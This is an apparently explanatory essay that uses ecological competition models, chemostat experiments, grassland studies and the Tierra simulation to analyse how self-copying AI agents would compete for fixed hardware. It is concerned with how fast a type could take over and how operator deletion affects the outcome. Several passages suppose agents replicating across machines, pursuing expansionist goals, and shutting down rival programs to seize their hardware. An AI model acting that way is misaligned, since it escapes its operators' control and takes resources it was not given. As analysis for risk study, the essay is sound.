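# Cheap self-copying and competition between AI agents: what happens when birth rates no longer slow a type's spread

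## What slows the spread of a type in nature, and what changes when it can be copied

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained AI model to pursue a task by acting on its own, such as by running commands or renting services. The model consists of numbers called weights, which a computer can copy like any other file. Anyone with spare hardware can start an identical agent, and in experiments in 2026, agents copied themselves from one computer to the next.

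Ecologists have long studied what happens when two types of organism draw on the same limited food or space and each multiplies at its own pace. Either both persist or one displaces the other. A plant may need a whole season to set seed, and an elephant carries its calf for nearly two years. Such slow reproduction limits how fast a type can increase, however good its circumstances. Some explanations of how rival types coexist depend on this limit and others do not, so the effect of removing it depends on which explanation applies.

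### Growth with and without a ceiling

Suppose that each member of a population adds new members, net of deaths, at a steady rate r, the growth rate. The population N then grows in proportion to its own size:

dN/dt = rN, which gives N(t) = N(0) · e^(rt)

This growth is exponential, so the number doubles every 0.69/r units of time. That is 69 years at 1% a year, or half an hour for the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* at its fastest. The growth rate r depends on how many offspring each member leaves and on the generation time, which is the time from a member's own start until it produces another working member.

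No population keeps this up. In 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst added the effect of crowding, and textbooks now write the resulting logistic equation as

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available resources can sustain. While N is small, the bracket is close to one and growth is nearly exponential. At half of K, each member multiplies at half the original rate, and at K growth stops. In *The struggle for existence*, a study of how this equation has misled biologists, Mallet (2012) concedes that it leaves out sexes, ages and delays, and that real populations seldom follow it closely, except for some single-celled organisms. He still defends it as the simplest useful approximation. Its assumptions fit copies of a program better than they fit most animals, because the copies have no sexes and no juvenile stage.

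### Two types on the same resources

The Lotka–Volterra competition equations extend the logistic to two types:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

The coefficient a₁₂ measures how strongly one member of type 2 crowds type 1. If it is 0.5, two members of type 2 take as much from type 1 as one extra member of type 1 would.

Whether both types last depends on what happens to each when it is rare. If type 2 fills the habitat alone, at K₂, and a few members of type 1 arrive, the newcomers multiply at the rate r₁(1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁), which is positive when K₁ > a₁₂K₂. Likewise, a few members of type 2 can multiply in a habitat full of type 1 when K₂ > a₂₁K₁. Coexistence, in which each type recovers whenever it becomes rare, requires both inequalities, so a full population of either type must leave the other some room to grow. For types with equal carrying capacities,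 this means that each crowds itself more than it crowds its rival, as when two bird species eat partly different insects.

Neither growth rate appears in the condition. Each r multiplies a whole bracket, so it affects how fast the newcomers increase or decrease, but not which of the two happens. With both carrying capacities at 1,000 and both coefficients at 0.5, the populations settle at 667 each, whether type 1 breeds as fast as type 2 or a thousand times as fast. If only one inequality holds, the type that can increase when rare eliminates the other, which is called competitive exclusion. If neither holds, the type that establishes itself first usually keeps the other out.

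In the standard equations, a difference in growth rate, r, cannot make one type exclude another. Mallet ran into this problem when studying two closely related *Heliconius* butterflies in Ecuador. They feed on the same plants and are nearly identical in size and habits, yet one lives in dry upland forest and the other in wet lowland, with a contact zone only five kilometres wide. He had supposed that they lived apart because each multiplied faster in its own climate.

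### Where speed matters after all

Growth rate does matter where the first arrival wins. In *Resilience Analysis for Competing Populations*, Fassoni and Braga (2019) worked out how growth rates change the starting numbers each type needs to win. Suppose each type crowds the other twice as hard as it crowds itself, and the first type is at 1% of its carrying capacity. A rival that grows equally fast must start above 1% to win, while one that grows twice as fast needs only about 0.05%.

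The effect reverses against an established type. If the first type has already filled the habitat, an equally fast rival must arrive at its own full carrying capacity to displace it, and the rival that breeds twice as fast must arrive with nearly double that. This is because r scales decline as well as growth, so when both types are overcrowded, the fast one dies back faster. Fassoni and Braga conclude that an abundant population that drastically slows its reproduction cannot be invaded. But an operator can delete a slow-copying software agent as quickly as a fast-copying one, so copying slowly may not protect an established agent as it does an established population in the equations.

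Growth rates also affect the outcome if the carrying capacity K rises with the growth rate r. The textbook equation makes r and K look independent, which Mallet attributes to an accident of notation. Verhulst's original version was dN/dt = rN − cN², where c is a crowding coefficient (Mallet writes it as α). Growth stops when N reaches r/c, so the carrying capacity depends on both r and crowding. Raymond Pearl's 1930 statistics textbook popularised the version with K, which suited his way of fitting curves to data, and later ecologists adopted it. The two versions are equivalent, but Verhulst's leads readers to expect K to change when birth or death rates change, while the textbook version leads them to expect it to stay the same.

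In 1992 the ecologist Lev Ginzburg objected to a prediction of the logistic equation. If an outside cause removes a constant fraction m of the population per unit of time, the equation predicts that the population will settle at K(1 − m/r) instead of K. Ginzburg wrote that most ecologists would expect it to still reach K, only later, and he trusted that intuition over the equation. Mallet thinks the intuition is wrong, since a population that balances gains against losses ought to shrink when the losses rise. He cites an analysis of 128 experiments with toxic chemicals in water that supports his view. The equilibrium population fell almost in proportion to the growth rate r, though this relation accounted for only about half of the variation.

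In Verhulst's form of the model, two types coexist if r₁/c₁₂ > r₂/c₂₂ and r₂/c₂₁ > r₁/c₁₁, with growth rates (r) on both sides of each inequality. In each crowding coefficient (c), the first subscript number marks the type that suffers the crowding and the second marks the type that causes it. If all four crowding coefficients are equal, the faster type always eliminates the slower one, and Mallet's first guess about the butterflies can be right.

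Losses that strike both types equally have a similar effect. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* (Abreu, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) tested a model of this on bacteria. In the model, a shared loss rate m changes the coefficient a₁₂, the crowding that type 1 suffers from type 2, to a₁₂(1 − m/r₂)/(1 − m/r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are the two growth rates. If type 1 grows at a rate of 1, type 2 grows at 0.5, and the loss rate is 0.4, the crowding that the fast type suffers from the slow one drops to a third, and the crowding in the other direction triples. A slow type that wins without these losses can therefore lose once they begin.

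### A stored file and a running copy

To apply this to AI agents, we have to decide what counts as a member of the population. Copying a model's weights takes almost no resources. vLLM's *Qwen3.6 27B*, a page of instructions for running a mid-sized open model, describes a compressed version whose weights take up about 22 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte disk can hold about 45 copies. But a stored copy does nothing until it is run. Running the model takes one GPU (the kind of chip that does most AI computing), or two at full precision, and occupies that hardware the whole time. Several agents can share one loaded model, which reduces the hardware each one ties up, but not to zero.

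The gap is wider for the largest open models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which anyone may download. But running it takes a machine with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, according to Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing.

Researchers who study self-copying agents use similar definitions, under which a copy must be a running agent and a stored file does not count. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term self-replication only when an agent has deployed its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a stricter definition, in which copying weights or acquiring a machine adds nothing to the population until there is another active system that can help add more. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*,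 count population in fixed units of compute (processing capacity), so a large agent comprises several units and the population size measures the compute in use.

Competitive exclusion from the hardware is reversible for as long as an agent's file survives, because the file, like a seed, can be stored and used later. An agent with no running copies can return as soon as somebody loads the file, whereas an animal species is extinct once its population falls to zero.

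Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, an essay on the moral claims of possibly conscious software, also describe exact copying as fast and easy provided that hardware is available. They say people can build more hardware quickly too, as long as its output pays for it. The limits on the world's supply of chips and electricity are a separate question, but over days or weeks, the number of places where an agent can run is roughly fixed.

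### Copies on a fixed stock of hardware

Birds that nest in boxes face a similar limit, and Mallet uses them to derive the logistic equation from births and deaths. There are T boxes, each with room for one female. Every female produces young at the rate b and dies at the rate m. Each young bird flies to a box picked at random and survives only if it is empty. The growth rate per bird is then

b − m − bN/T

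and the population settles at T(1 − m/b), somewhat below the number of boxes, because deaths keep emptying some of them. If the birth rate is twice the death rate, half the boxes stand empty. An agent that produces one copy an hour and loses one in a thousand hours would fill 99.9% of its places.

The textbook equation with a fixed carrying capacity K describes the total number of fast-copying agents well, because the ceiling is practically the hardware itself. It describes competition between two types less well. If both types can use the same places and need equally many, their carrying capacities are equal and both competition coefficients are one, which is exactly on the border between coexistence and exclusion. The faster type increases its share only while empty places remain. Suppose two types start with one copy each on 10,000 places, and one multiplies twice as fast as the other.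 By the time the hardware is full, the fast type occupies about 9,900 places and the slow one about 100, and these shares stay the same if no copy is ever removed.

When copies are removed, the numbers of each type can change again. Each lost copy opens a place, and the type that copies faster relative to its losses is more likely to fill it, so the slow type gradually loses its 100 places. The nest-box version therefore suits copies on a fixed stock of hardware, because it keeps births and losses separate. The textbook version is the special case in which no copies are removed. Both versions assume that a newcomer can't take an occupied place, which is false if an agent can shut down a rival and replace it.

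### How long a takeover takes

If type 1 grows at rate r₁ and type 2 at rate r₂, the ratio of their populations, N₁/N₂, changes by a factor of e^((r₁−r₂)t) over time t. For type 1 to go from one in a million to half the population, this ratio must grow about a million-fold. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so this takes a time of 13.8/(r₁ − r₂).

| Advantage of the faster type | Time from one in a million to half |
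|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1,380 years |
| 1% a day | 3.8 years |
| One doubling a day relative to the other type | 20 days |
| One doubling an hour relative to the other type | 20 hours |

How fast a type spreads depends only on the difference between the growth rates, whether the total is growing, steady or shrinking. Starting out rare delays a takeover surprisingly little: a type that begins at one in a billion needs half as long again. The rule also holds in the long run when there are random shocks. In Lo and Zhao's version, where shocks strike whole generations, the difference between average growth rates still determines how the relative sizes of two types change.

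A type that reproduces slowly cannot have a large advantage per year, because its whole growth rate is small. The most direct effect of fast copying is to raise the possible gap between two types' growth rates from a few per cent a year to as much as a doubling every hour. At that pace, people would have less than a day to notice and respond, instead of centuries.

The last row of the table assumes spare hardware. A single copy that doubles every hour becomes about a million copies in 20 hours, and each of them needs somewhere to run. When the hardware is full, a new copy can start only after an old one is removed, so the removal rate limits how fast a type can spread. If 1% of all copies disappear each day, a new type that copies twice as fast as the resident one needs about four years to rise from one in a million to half of all copies. Even a type that filled every vacated place immediately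 would need 69 days, because it takes that long for half the places to become vacant. Turnover could be much quicker. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour frequent deletion of obsolete digital minds, with the newest edition starting immediately on the same hardware.

### Agents that want enough and agents that want more

Types of agent can differ in their goals as well as in their speed. A bounded agent has goals that call for only a limited amount of resources or copies. Shulman and Bostrom give extreme examples of preferences that are easy to satisfy: that a particular red button be pressed at least once, or that at least fourteen stars exist. Once the button has been pressed, more hardware does nothing further to satisfy the first preference. An expansionist agent turns any surplus into more copies or more resources. The "self-directed" instances in Lo and Zhao's model,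 which put everything they earn into replication, are a pure case. A bounded agent may still copy itself as fast as any other until it has enough.

If type 1 is the bounded type, its restraint appears in the equations as extra self-crowding, a larger c₁₁. In Verhulst's version of the coexistence condition, c₁₁ appears only in the inequality that decides whether the expansionist type can invade, and a larger value helps the expansionist. Whether the bounded type can recover from rarity depends on its growth rate and on how strongly its rival crowds it, and its restraint changes neither. A bounded type with some advantage when rare, such as the ability to run on old chips that its rival cannot use, can persist in modest numbers beside an expansionist one, but it dwindles without any such advantage.

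The terms of these equations suggest four questions that apply to both prairie grasses and computer worms. The first is how much time and material a new copy takes, which sets the growth rate. The second is what caps the total, and the third is what removes copies and how often. The fourth is whether a slower or self-limiting type survives. Only observation or experiment can answer that one, because the equations allow either result.

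## Bacteria and prairie grasses: when breeding speed decides the winner and when it does not

Microbiologists can watch competitive exclusion in a chemostat, a stirred vessel with nutrient solution flowing in at a constant rate and the mixture flowing out equally fast. The inflow limits how many cells the vessel can support. The outflow removes every strain at the same loss rate m, and a strain that divides too slowly to replace those losses disappears. Because conditions stay constant, experimenters can measure two strains separately, predict which will win, and then put them together to test the prediction.

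### The nutrient level at which a strain breaks even

Bacteria grow faster when they have more nutrient, up to a limit. The biologist Jacques Monod described this with a simple curve. If R is the nutrient concentration in the vessel, each cell adds new cells at the rate rR/(h + R). Here r is the growth rate when nutrient is plentiful, and h, the half-saturation constant, is the concentration at which growth reaches half of r. A low h means that a strain grows well on very little. After losses, the growth per cell is

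rR/(h + R) − m

This is zero when rR = m(h + R), and solving for R gives the break-even concentration

R* = h·m/(r − m)

The formula applies only if r is larger than m, since otherwise the strain declines at any nutrient level. The strain increases when the nutrient level is above R* and declines when it is below.

When two strains share the vessel, the one with the lower R* wins. It keeps increasing and consuming more nutrient until the concentration falls to its own R*, where the other strain can no longer replace its losses. *Sensitivity and Bifurcation Analysis of a DAE Model* (2018), which gives the same formula for an ordinary chemostat, credits the mathematical proof to Hsu. Masci, Grognard and colleagues (2012), in *Competition between phytoplankton and bacteria*, state the rule for any number of species, provided the vessel is well mixed, only one nutrient is in short supply, and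 the flow and nutrient supply stay constant.

The formula leaves out how much nutrient it takes to build a new cell. That amount affects how large a population the inflow can support, but not which strain wins. In *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation*, Burson, Stomp and colleagues (2019) grew two kinds of North Sea plankton, the tiny cyanobacterium *Cyanobium* and the alga *Nannochloropsis*, on limited nitrogen. *Cyanobium* contained about six times as much nitrogen per unit of volume and reached a much smaller total volume when grown alone. But it drew nitrogen down to 4.85 micromoles per litre, against 5.43 for the alga, and it won when the two grew together. By the same logic, an AI agent that needs more hardware per copy could displace one that needs less, if its copies can keep replacing their losses when less hardware is free.

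### Three contests between bacteria

Stephen Hansen and Stephen Hubbell tested the rule in *Single-nutrient microbial competition* (*Science*, 1980). They used bacteria that could not make the amino acid tryptophan and had to take it from the solution. They measured r and h for each strain, calculated its R*, and then grew the strains in competition.

| Contest | Strain | r (per hour) | h (µg per litre) | R* (µg per litre) | Outcome |
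|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, m = 0.06 | *Escherichia coli* | 0.81 | 3.0 | 0.24 | won |
| | *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 0.91 | 310 | 21.9 | disappeared |
| 2, m = 0.075 | *E. coli*, resistant to nalidixic acid | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.20 | disappeared |
| | *E. coli*, sensitive to nalidixic acid | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.14 | won |
| 3, m = 0.075, with nalidixic acid | *E. coli*, resistant | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.20 | persisted |
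| | *E. coli*, sensitive | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.20 | persisted |

In the first contest *E. coli* beat *Pseudomonas*, even though *Pseudomonas* could breed 12% faster when tryptophan was abundant. Plunder, Burkard and colleagues (2022) reused this pair of species in *Determination of phage load and administration time*, which models virus treatments for bacterial infections. After adjusting for the limited nutrient, they put the growth rates at 0.79 per hour for *E. coli* and 0.22 for *Pseudomonas*. *Pseudomonas* grows faster only above about 2,500 micrograms of tryptophan per litre, 25 times the concentration that Hansen and Hubbell supplied.

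In the second contest, both strains came from *E. coli* and had the same half-saturation constant, so only their growth rates differed, and the faster one won. For the third, Hansen and Hubbell added a small dose of nalidixic acid, an antibiotic that slowed the sensitive strain's growth to 0.41 an hour, against 0.68 for its rival. The slower strain also had a lower half-saturation constant, which made the two values of R* almost equal. Both strains survived to the end of the experiment, although one could breed two-thirds faster than the other.

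Such a tie is not coexistence in the strict sense, because neither strain gains an advantage when it becomes rare. Nothing restores the balance after a chance loss, so the strains' shares drift at random until one disappears. In a standard model of random births and deaths, if two equal types each start with half of N places, one disappears after about 0.69N lifetimes on average. For 10,000 agents that each run for a month, that is nearly 600 years. If each runs for only an hour, it is about nine months. Copies of the same weights on the same hardware are equal types, so with rapid turnover the descendants of one copy could eventually replace the rest without any advantage.

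### What happens when r becomes very large

If h and m stay the same while r grows, R* gets close to h·m/r and so shrinks towards zero. *Pseudomonas* could have beaten *E. coli* this way only with a growth rate of about 78 an hour, which means doubling every 32 seconds. No bacterium grows nearly that fast, but software can copy itself at that rate.

But h need not stay the same. When nutrient is scarce, growth is close to (r/h)·R, so the ratio r/h measures how well a cell gathers nutrient. A mutation that speeds up cell division without improving gathering leaves r/h unchanged, so h rises in proportion to r. R* then levels off at m divided by r/h instead of falling to zero. For *Pseudomonas*, it would fall from 21.9 to 20.4 micrograms per litre, still 85 times the level at which *E. coli* breaks even. Even near-instant breeding helps a type very little if finding material was what limited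 its growth.

For agents on a fixed stock of hardware, the scarce resource is an empty place. In the nest-box model, where young birds look for empty boxes, a type's numbers hold steady when the share of empty places equals m/b, its loss rate divided by its birth rate. This share is the type's R*. Suppose copies of both types fail once in a thousand hours on average. A type that copies itself every hour holds steady with 0.1% of places empty, while one that takes a day per copy needs 2.4%. The hourly type spreads until only 0.1% of places are empty, which is too few for the daily type to replace its losses, so the daily type disappears.

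The losing type declines slowly, because even a type that adds no new members shrinks only as fast as it loses existing ones. In the first contest, the *Pseudomonas* population at the nutrient level set by *E. coli* would halve about every 12 hours, almost as fast as the flow would carry away dead particles. The population of the daily type of agent in the example would halve about once a month.

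### How well the rule has held up

Ecologists have tested the R* rule many times since. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a survey in which about 75% of tests supported the rule, and another of 25 plankton studies, 23 of which supported it strongly. Masci and colleagues report that in a lake, the algae with the lowest requirements for phosphate or silicate won when those nutrients were scarce. Most of this evidence comes from small organisms with short generations, living in well-mixed water. Ecologists have run far fewer tests in natural communities where conditions change.

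The winner under the rule can also change with circumstances. *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient* used measurements of two algae to predict that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20°C and that *Synedra* would win above it. Experiments from 8 to 24°C confirmed this. Loss rates can also reverse the order, particularly when they differ between types. *Resource competition modeling suggests hydrogen peroxide determines competitive outcomes among oligotrophic cyanobacteria* applies the formula to *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus*, two of the ocean's most common photosynthetic bacteria. *Prochlorococcus* has the lower R* in clean water, but hydrogen peroxide damages it and so increases its losses. At about 80 picomoles of peroxide per millilitre, a level that occurs in the sea, *Synechococcus* becomes the better competitor. Similarly, an operator who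 deletes one type of agent more often than another raises that type's R* and can change the winner without changing how fast either type copies itself.

The formula assumes that competitors affect one another only through the nutrient, and bacteria often break that assumption. *Microbial experiments reveal surprising tradeoff* reports seven pairings in which a slow-growing species dominated a fast-growing one. To look for a cause, the experimenters grew each species in liquid that another had already used. Some fast growers did badly in liquid left by slow ones, which could explain three of the seven cases. The other four had no definite explanation.

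### Weaker grasses that arrive first

In the chemostat, all cells share the same nutrient supply, but a plant on land competes mainly with its neighbours, and a gap in the vegetation may stay empty until a seed lands there. A grass that loses every direct contest can therefore persist by reaching gaps before its stronger rivals do. Gross (2008) traces this idea, the competition–colonisation trade-off, to Levins and Culver (1971), Hastings (1980) and David Tilman's *Competition and biodiversity in spatially structured habitats* (1994). Tilman applied it to Minnesota grasslands.

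The model divides the land into many patches, each large enough for one plant. Let p₁ be the share of patches held by the stronger type and p₂ the share held by the weaker one. Each occupied patch sends out colonists at the rate c₁ or c₂, and plants of both types die at the loss rate m:

dp₁/dt = c₁p₁(1 − p₁) − mp₁

dp₂/dt = c₂p₂(1 − p₁ − p₂) − mp₂ − c₁p₁p₂

The stronger type can settle on any patch it does not already hold, and it immediately displaces any weaker plant there, so p₂ does not appear in the first equation. The weaker type can settle only on empty patches, and the last term in its equation represents the plants that the stronger type displaces.

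The stronger type settles at p₁ = 1 − m/c₁, which leaves a share m/c₁ of the patches free of it. Now let a few plants of the weaker type arrive. They find empty patches at the rate c₂·m/c₁, they die at the rate m, and they lose patches to the stronger type at the rate c₁(1 − m/c₁) = c₁ − m. The weaker type increases if its gains exceed both losses together:

c₂·m/c₁ > m + (c₁ − m) = c₁

and therefore

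c₂ > c₁²/m

The square appears because a stronger type that breeds faster leaves fewer gaps for the weaker type and also sooner takes over the patches the weaker type occupies. With m = 0.1, the requirement grows as follows.

| Stronger type's rate c₁ | Patches it leaves free | Rate c₂ the weaker type needs | Ratio c₂/c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | more than 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 20% | more than 2.5 | 5 |
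| 2 | 5% | more than 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 1% | more than 1,000 | 100 |

The weaker type therefore depends on a demographic brake on its rival, meaning that the time or resources needed to produce new members slow the rival's increase. If the stronger type copies itself ten times faster, the weaker one must copy itself a hundred times faster to survive. Suppose the stronger agent can take over any machine, copies itself once an hour and lasts a thousand hours. A weaker agent could then survive only by copying itself more than a thousand times an hour, or more than once every 3.6 seconds. Loading a large model onto a chip can take longer than that. If both types copy equally fast, the condition becomes c < m, which means that agents are lost faster than they copy themselves and neither type can survive.

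Higher losses help the weaker type. With c₁ = 2, raising the loss rate of both types from 0.1 to 1 lowers the c₂ that the weaker type needs from 40 to 4. If only the stronger type has the higher loss rate, the weaker type needs a c₂ of just over 2.2. Fires and grazing animals can help weaker plants in a grassland this way, and an operator who often deletes the dominant agent would help weaker agents on a computer network.

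### What the Minnesota fields showed

Tilman and David Wedin planted native and introduced perennial grasses, separately and in mixtures, at Cedar Creek, a reserve north of Minneapolis with poor, sandy soil. On soil low in nitrogen, little bluestem and big bluestem reduced nitrogen to the lowest levels when grown alone. As the R* rule predicts, these two species largely displaced the other grasses in mixtures within about five years, whichever type had started out more common.

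The grasses arrived in the abandoned fields in the reverse order. Ticklegrass and quackgrass appeared within the first few years, while the bluestems took a decade or more. The early arrivals put more of their growth into seed or creeping underground stems. The bluestems put more into roots, which helps to explain why they used nitrogen so well. A plant cannot use the same material for both, which gave Tilman a physical reason for the trade-off. An AI agent does not face this trade-off, because copying its weights takes almost no resources and leaves the original as capable as before.

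In a later experiment, Tilman sowed seeds of up to 54 species in established grassland at Cedar Creek, and after four years the plots had roughly 80% more species. Many plants had evidently been absent only because their seeds had not arrived. But the species already present hardly declined, so the experiment gives stronger support to the claim that dispersal limits plants than to the model's claim that strong arrivals displace weak residents.

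Douglas Yu and Howard Wilson disputed that claim in *The competition-colonization trade-off is dead; long live the competition-colonization trade-off* (2001), arguing that a seedling rarely kills an adult plant, however good a competitor it may become. If newcomers can only take patches whose owners have died, the second type no longer loses occupied patches, but both types need the same gaps. Without some further difference between them, the model then works like the nest boxes, and the type with the higher ratio of colonisation to losses eliminates the other. Frederick Adler and Julio Mosquera (2000) questioned Tilman's assumption that an almost imperceptible advantage is enough to win every contest, which lets the model fit in an unlimited number of species. When they made the outcome depend more gradually on the difference between competitors, the number of species that could coexist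 became limited.

Livingston (2012), in *Competition colonization dynamics in experimental bacterial metacommunities*, tested the model in the laboratory with two bacterial strains, one a strong competitor and the other a fast coloniser, in many small cultures that represented patches. Depending on the settings, the model predicted that both strains would persist, only the competitor would, only the coloniser would, or neither would. The share of cultures that each strain occupied agreed well with the predictions. The result confirms the reasoning behind the model, but because the experimenters controlled the transfers between cultures, it cannot show how often wild plants meet the model's assumptions.

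Software may meet the most disputed assumption of Tilman's model more closely than grass does. A program with control of a machine can stop another program and start its own copy within minutes, so an established program has no advantage over a new one. Tilman's equations apply to agents with this ability, and fast copying by the stronger type eliminates the weaker type's refuge. Otherwise, the nest-box model applies and the faster copier wins.

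### Feast and famine

Stephen Pacala and Mark Rees (1998) offered another reason why early grasses persist. A disturbance leaves light and nutrients unused for a while, and some plants grow faster than others in those rich conditions. The faster growers can do well even if the seeds of their slower rivals arrive at the same time, as long as resource levels vary.

Variation of this kind can let two types coexist on a single nutrient, which the R* rule rules out when conditions are constant. Ecologists call the type that grows fast when the nutrient is plentiful an opportunist, and the type that still grows when it is scarce a gleaner. In *Context-Dependent Competition in a Model Gut Bacterial Community*, diluting the rich growth medium to a tenth of its strength reversed the outcome of competition between two strains of *E. coli*. If such strains live where plenty and scarcity alternate, each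 has the advantage part of the time. For both to last, each must recover whenever it becomes rare, which can happen because each type changes how long the periods of plenty and scarcity last.

Suppose an experimenter feeds a culture once a day and carries over only a hundredth of the cells, so a type must multiply 100-fold a day to keep its numbers. The opportunist grows at a rate of 1 an hour when food is plentiful and not at all when it is scarce. The gleaner grows at 0.6 an hour when food is plentiful and 0.12 when it is scarce. In a culture full of opportunists, food becomes scarce after 4.6 hours. A few gleaners multiply 16-fold in that time and another tenfold on the remaining food over the rest of the day. Together that is more than 100-fold, so they increase. In a culture full of gleaners, food stays plentiful for up to 7.7 hours, if the scarce food left afterward feeds such a large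 population only briefly. A few opportunists multiply about 2,000-fold in that time, so they increase too.

If only the opportunist becomes a hundred times faster, the feast ends in under three minutes. Gleaners then multiply only 18-fold a day, too little to make up for the dilution, and they disappear. If the gleaner also becomes a hundred times faster, it survives easily, because the opportunist still cannot use the remains. The original gleaner could also survive on the remains alone if the experimenter diluted the culture less, carrying over a tenth of the cells each day. Fast copying therefore ends coexistence that depends on a slow feast, but not coexistence that depends on a difference in what each type can use.

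In *Seasonal resource oscillations maintain diversity in bacterial microcosms*, Spencer, Saxer and colleagues studied two types of *E. coli* that had evolved from one ancestor in the same culture. They found that seasonal changes in the available resources kept both types in the population, and that each type's success depended on how common it was. Both types could multiply many times within one season, so neither was a slow breeder that needed protection.

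Among AI agents, a gleaner might be a small model that runs on idle or outdated chips, and an opportunist might be a large model that is worth running only when good chips are cheap. How well both types would survive also depends on how long the bad seasons last. A type that makes no new copies loses about a quarter of its members in a month at a loss rate of 1% a day, but at a loss rate of 0.5 an hour, only six in a million remain after a single day. When good conditions return, quick copying makes up such losses just as fast if at least one copy is still running or somebody restarts the agent from its stored file.

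### Coexistence that does not depend on slow breeding

When copying is nearly instant, the trade-off between competing and colonising no longer keeps the weaker type alive, because that type has no resource of its own and depends on a head start. Types that use different resources do not need a head start. They can coexist if a full population of each type leaves something the other can live on, as in the two Lotka–Volterra inequalities.

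Burson and colleagues found that *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis* were almost equal competitors for scarce phosphorus, drawing it down to 0.23 and 0.22 micromoles per litre respectively. If the two species had been equal in every respect, their shares should have drifted at random. To test this, the experimenters started one vessel with 50 times as much *Cyanobium* by volume and another with 50 times as much *Nannochloropsis*, and both moved towards the same stable mixture. The species absorb different colours of light, so each had a part of the spectrum that the other used less. The experimenters ran each contest only once, because such experiments take months, but the convergence from opposite starting points is hard to attribute to chance.

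Even this kind of coexistence can fail if only one type speeds up. Suppose two types both need nutrients A and B, and each has a growth rate of 1 and a loss rate of 0.1. Type 1 has a half-saturation constant of 1 for A and 2 for B, and type 2 has the reverse. Each has the lower R* for one nutrient, so they can coexist. If type 1's growth rate rises above 1.9 while its half-saturation constants stay the same, it has the lower R* for both nutrients and displaces type 2. If both growth rates rise equally, each type keeps the lower R* for the same nutrient as before, so they can still coexist. Types that cannot use each other's resource are safe in either case. For example, an agent written for one kind of chip cannot take places on another kind, however quickly it multiplies.

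A type can also last if its rivals stay at a distance. Masci and colleagues analysed bacteria that live attached to a surface or in clumps, where they crowd their own kind more than they crowd others. In their model, the growth of these bacteria depends on the nutrient available per cell of the same species, so a rare species grows almost as if nutrient were plentiful. Several attached species can share a vessel with one free-floating species, the one with the lowest R*, which eliminates all its free-floating rivals.

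The attached bacteria resemble bounded agents in that their own numbers limit their growth, but they survive because they have protected access to nutrient. A bounded agent that merely stops copying when it has enough lacks this protection. The attached population at equilibrium is proportional to the nutrient concentration that the free-floating species leaves. If a faster free-floating species lowers that concentration to a tenth, the attached population also shrinks to a tenth, but it survives as long as it can still outgrow its losses when rare.

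## Digital organisms: self-copying programs that share limited resources

Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves inside a computer. They resemble AI agents in that copying takes seconds or less and every copy needs processor time and memory. They are easier to study than living things, because no experimenter can make a grass breed a thousand times faster to see whether its rivals survive. But they are far simpler than AI agents, often fewer than a hundred instructions long, and they change only through random errors and the mixing of one program's code with another's.

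### Tierra: a full memory and a queue for deletion

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer with its own machine language, and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He kept its programs inside a simulation partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses nobody could eradicate.

Ray wrote one program by hand, an 80-instruction ancestor that did nothing but copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted one address from the other to get its length, and requested a free block of memory that long. It then copied itself into the block one instruction at a time and released the copy, which received its own simulated processor. The first copy took 839 steps, and each later one took 813.

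The memory had room for 60,000 instructions, and the processors ran in turn. Once programs filled about 80% of the memory, a routine Ray called the reaper began deleting them from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom, so the reaper usually deleted older ones first. A program moved up the queue when one of its instructions failed, and down when it succeeded at certain difficult instructions.

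In Tierra, a single ancestor multiplied into about 375 programs, which filled the memory after some 400,000 steps, or about two minutes on Ray's laptop. From then on, most programs copied themselves only once before the reaper deleted them. When memory is full, programs leave one successor each on average, however fast they can copy. The reaper made room whenever a new program needed it, so births and deletions happened as fast as the processors allowed. If it had deleted only one program every 100,000 steps, there would have been only one birth in that time, although the programs could have made about 120 copies.

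Fast copying still helped a program take more of the vacated memory. With mutation switched off, Ray put programs of different lengths together in pairs. A 79-instruction program and an 80-instruction program coexisted in a repeating cycle. An 89-instruction program that needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself disappeared within a million steps.

Ray's rule for sharing processor time also affected which programs did well. When every program got equal time, short ones had an advantage because they had less to copy. When he gave out time in proportion to length, programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, and then programs of 400 to 800 instructions abruptly replaced them. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray also reports that evolving programs improved their copying efficiency by a factor of 5.75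 within a few hours.

### Parasites that need slower hosts

Within the first few million steps of a run, shorter programs that could not copy themselves alone usually appeared. In one case, a single error turned the marker of the ancestor's copying routine into an end marker. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions and produced offspring that lacked the routine. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another's memory but let them read and execute one another's code. The short offspring could therefore run a neighbour's copying routine if they found one within 200 to 400 instructions.

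Ray called these programs parasites. They did their hosts no direct harm, but they had only slightly more than half as much code to copy, so they competed strongly for memory. When hosts became scarce, parasites failed to find a copying routine, accumulated errors and rose to the top of the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, followed by the parasites, in cycles like those of predators and prey. The parasites copied faster but never took over, because they could not copy themselves without the hosts.

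This protection ended when the dependence did. Some hosts evolved immunity, and some parasites evolved a way around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured parasites' processors and used them to copy hyper-parasite code. They could also copy themselves without help, and drove the parasites to extinction.

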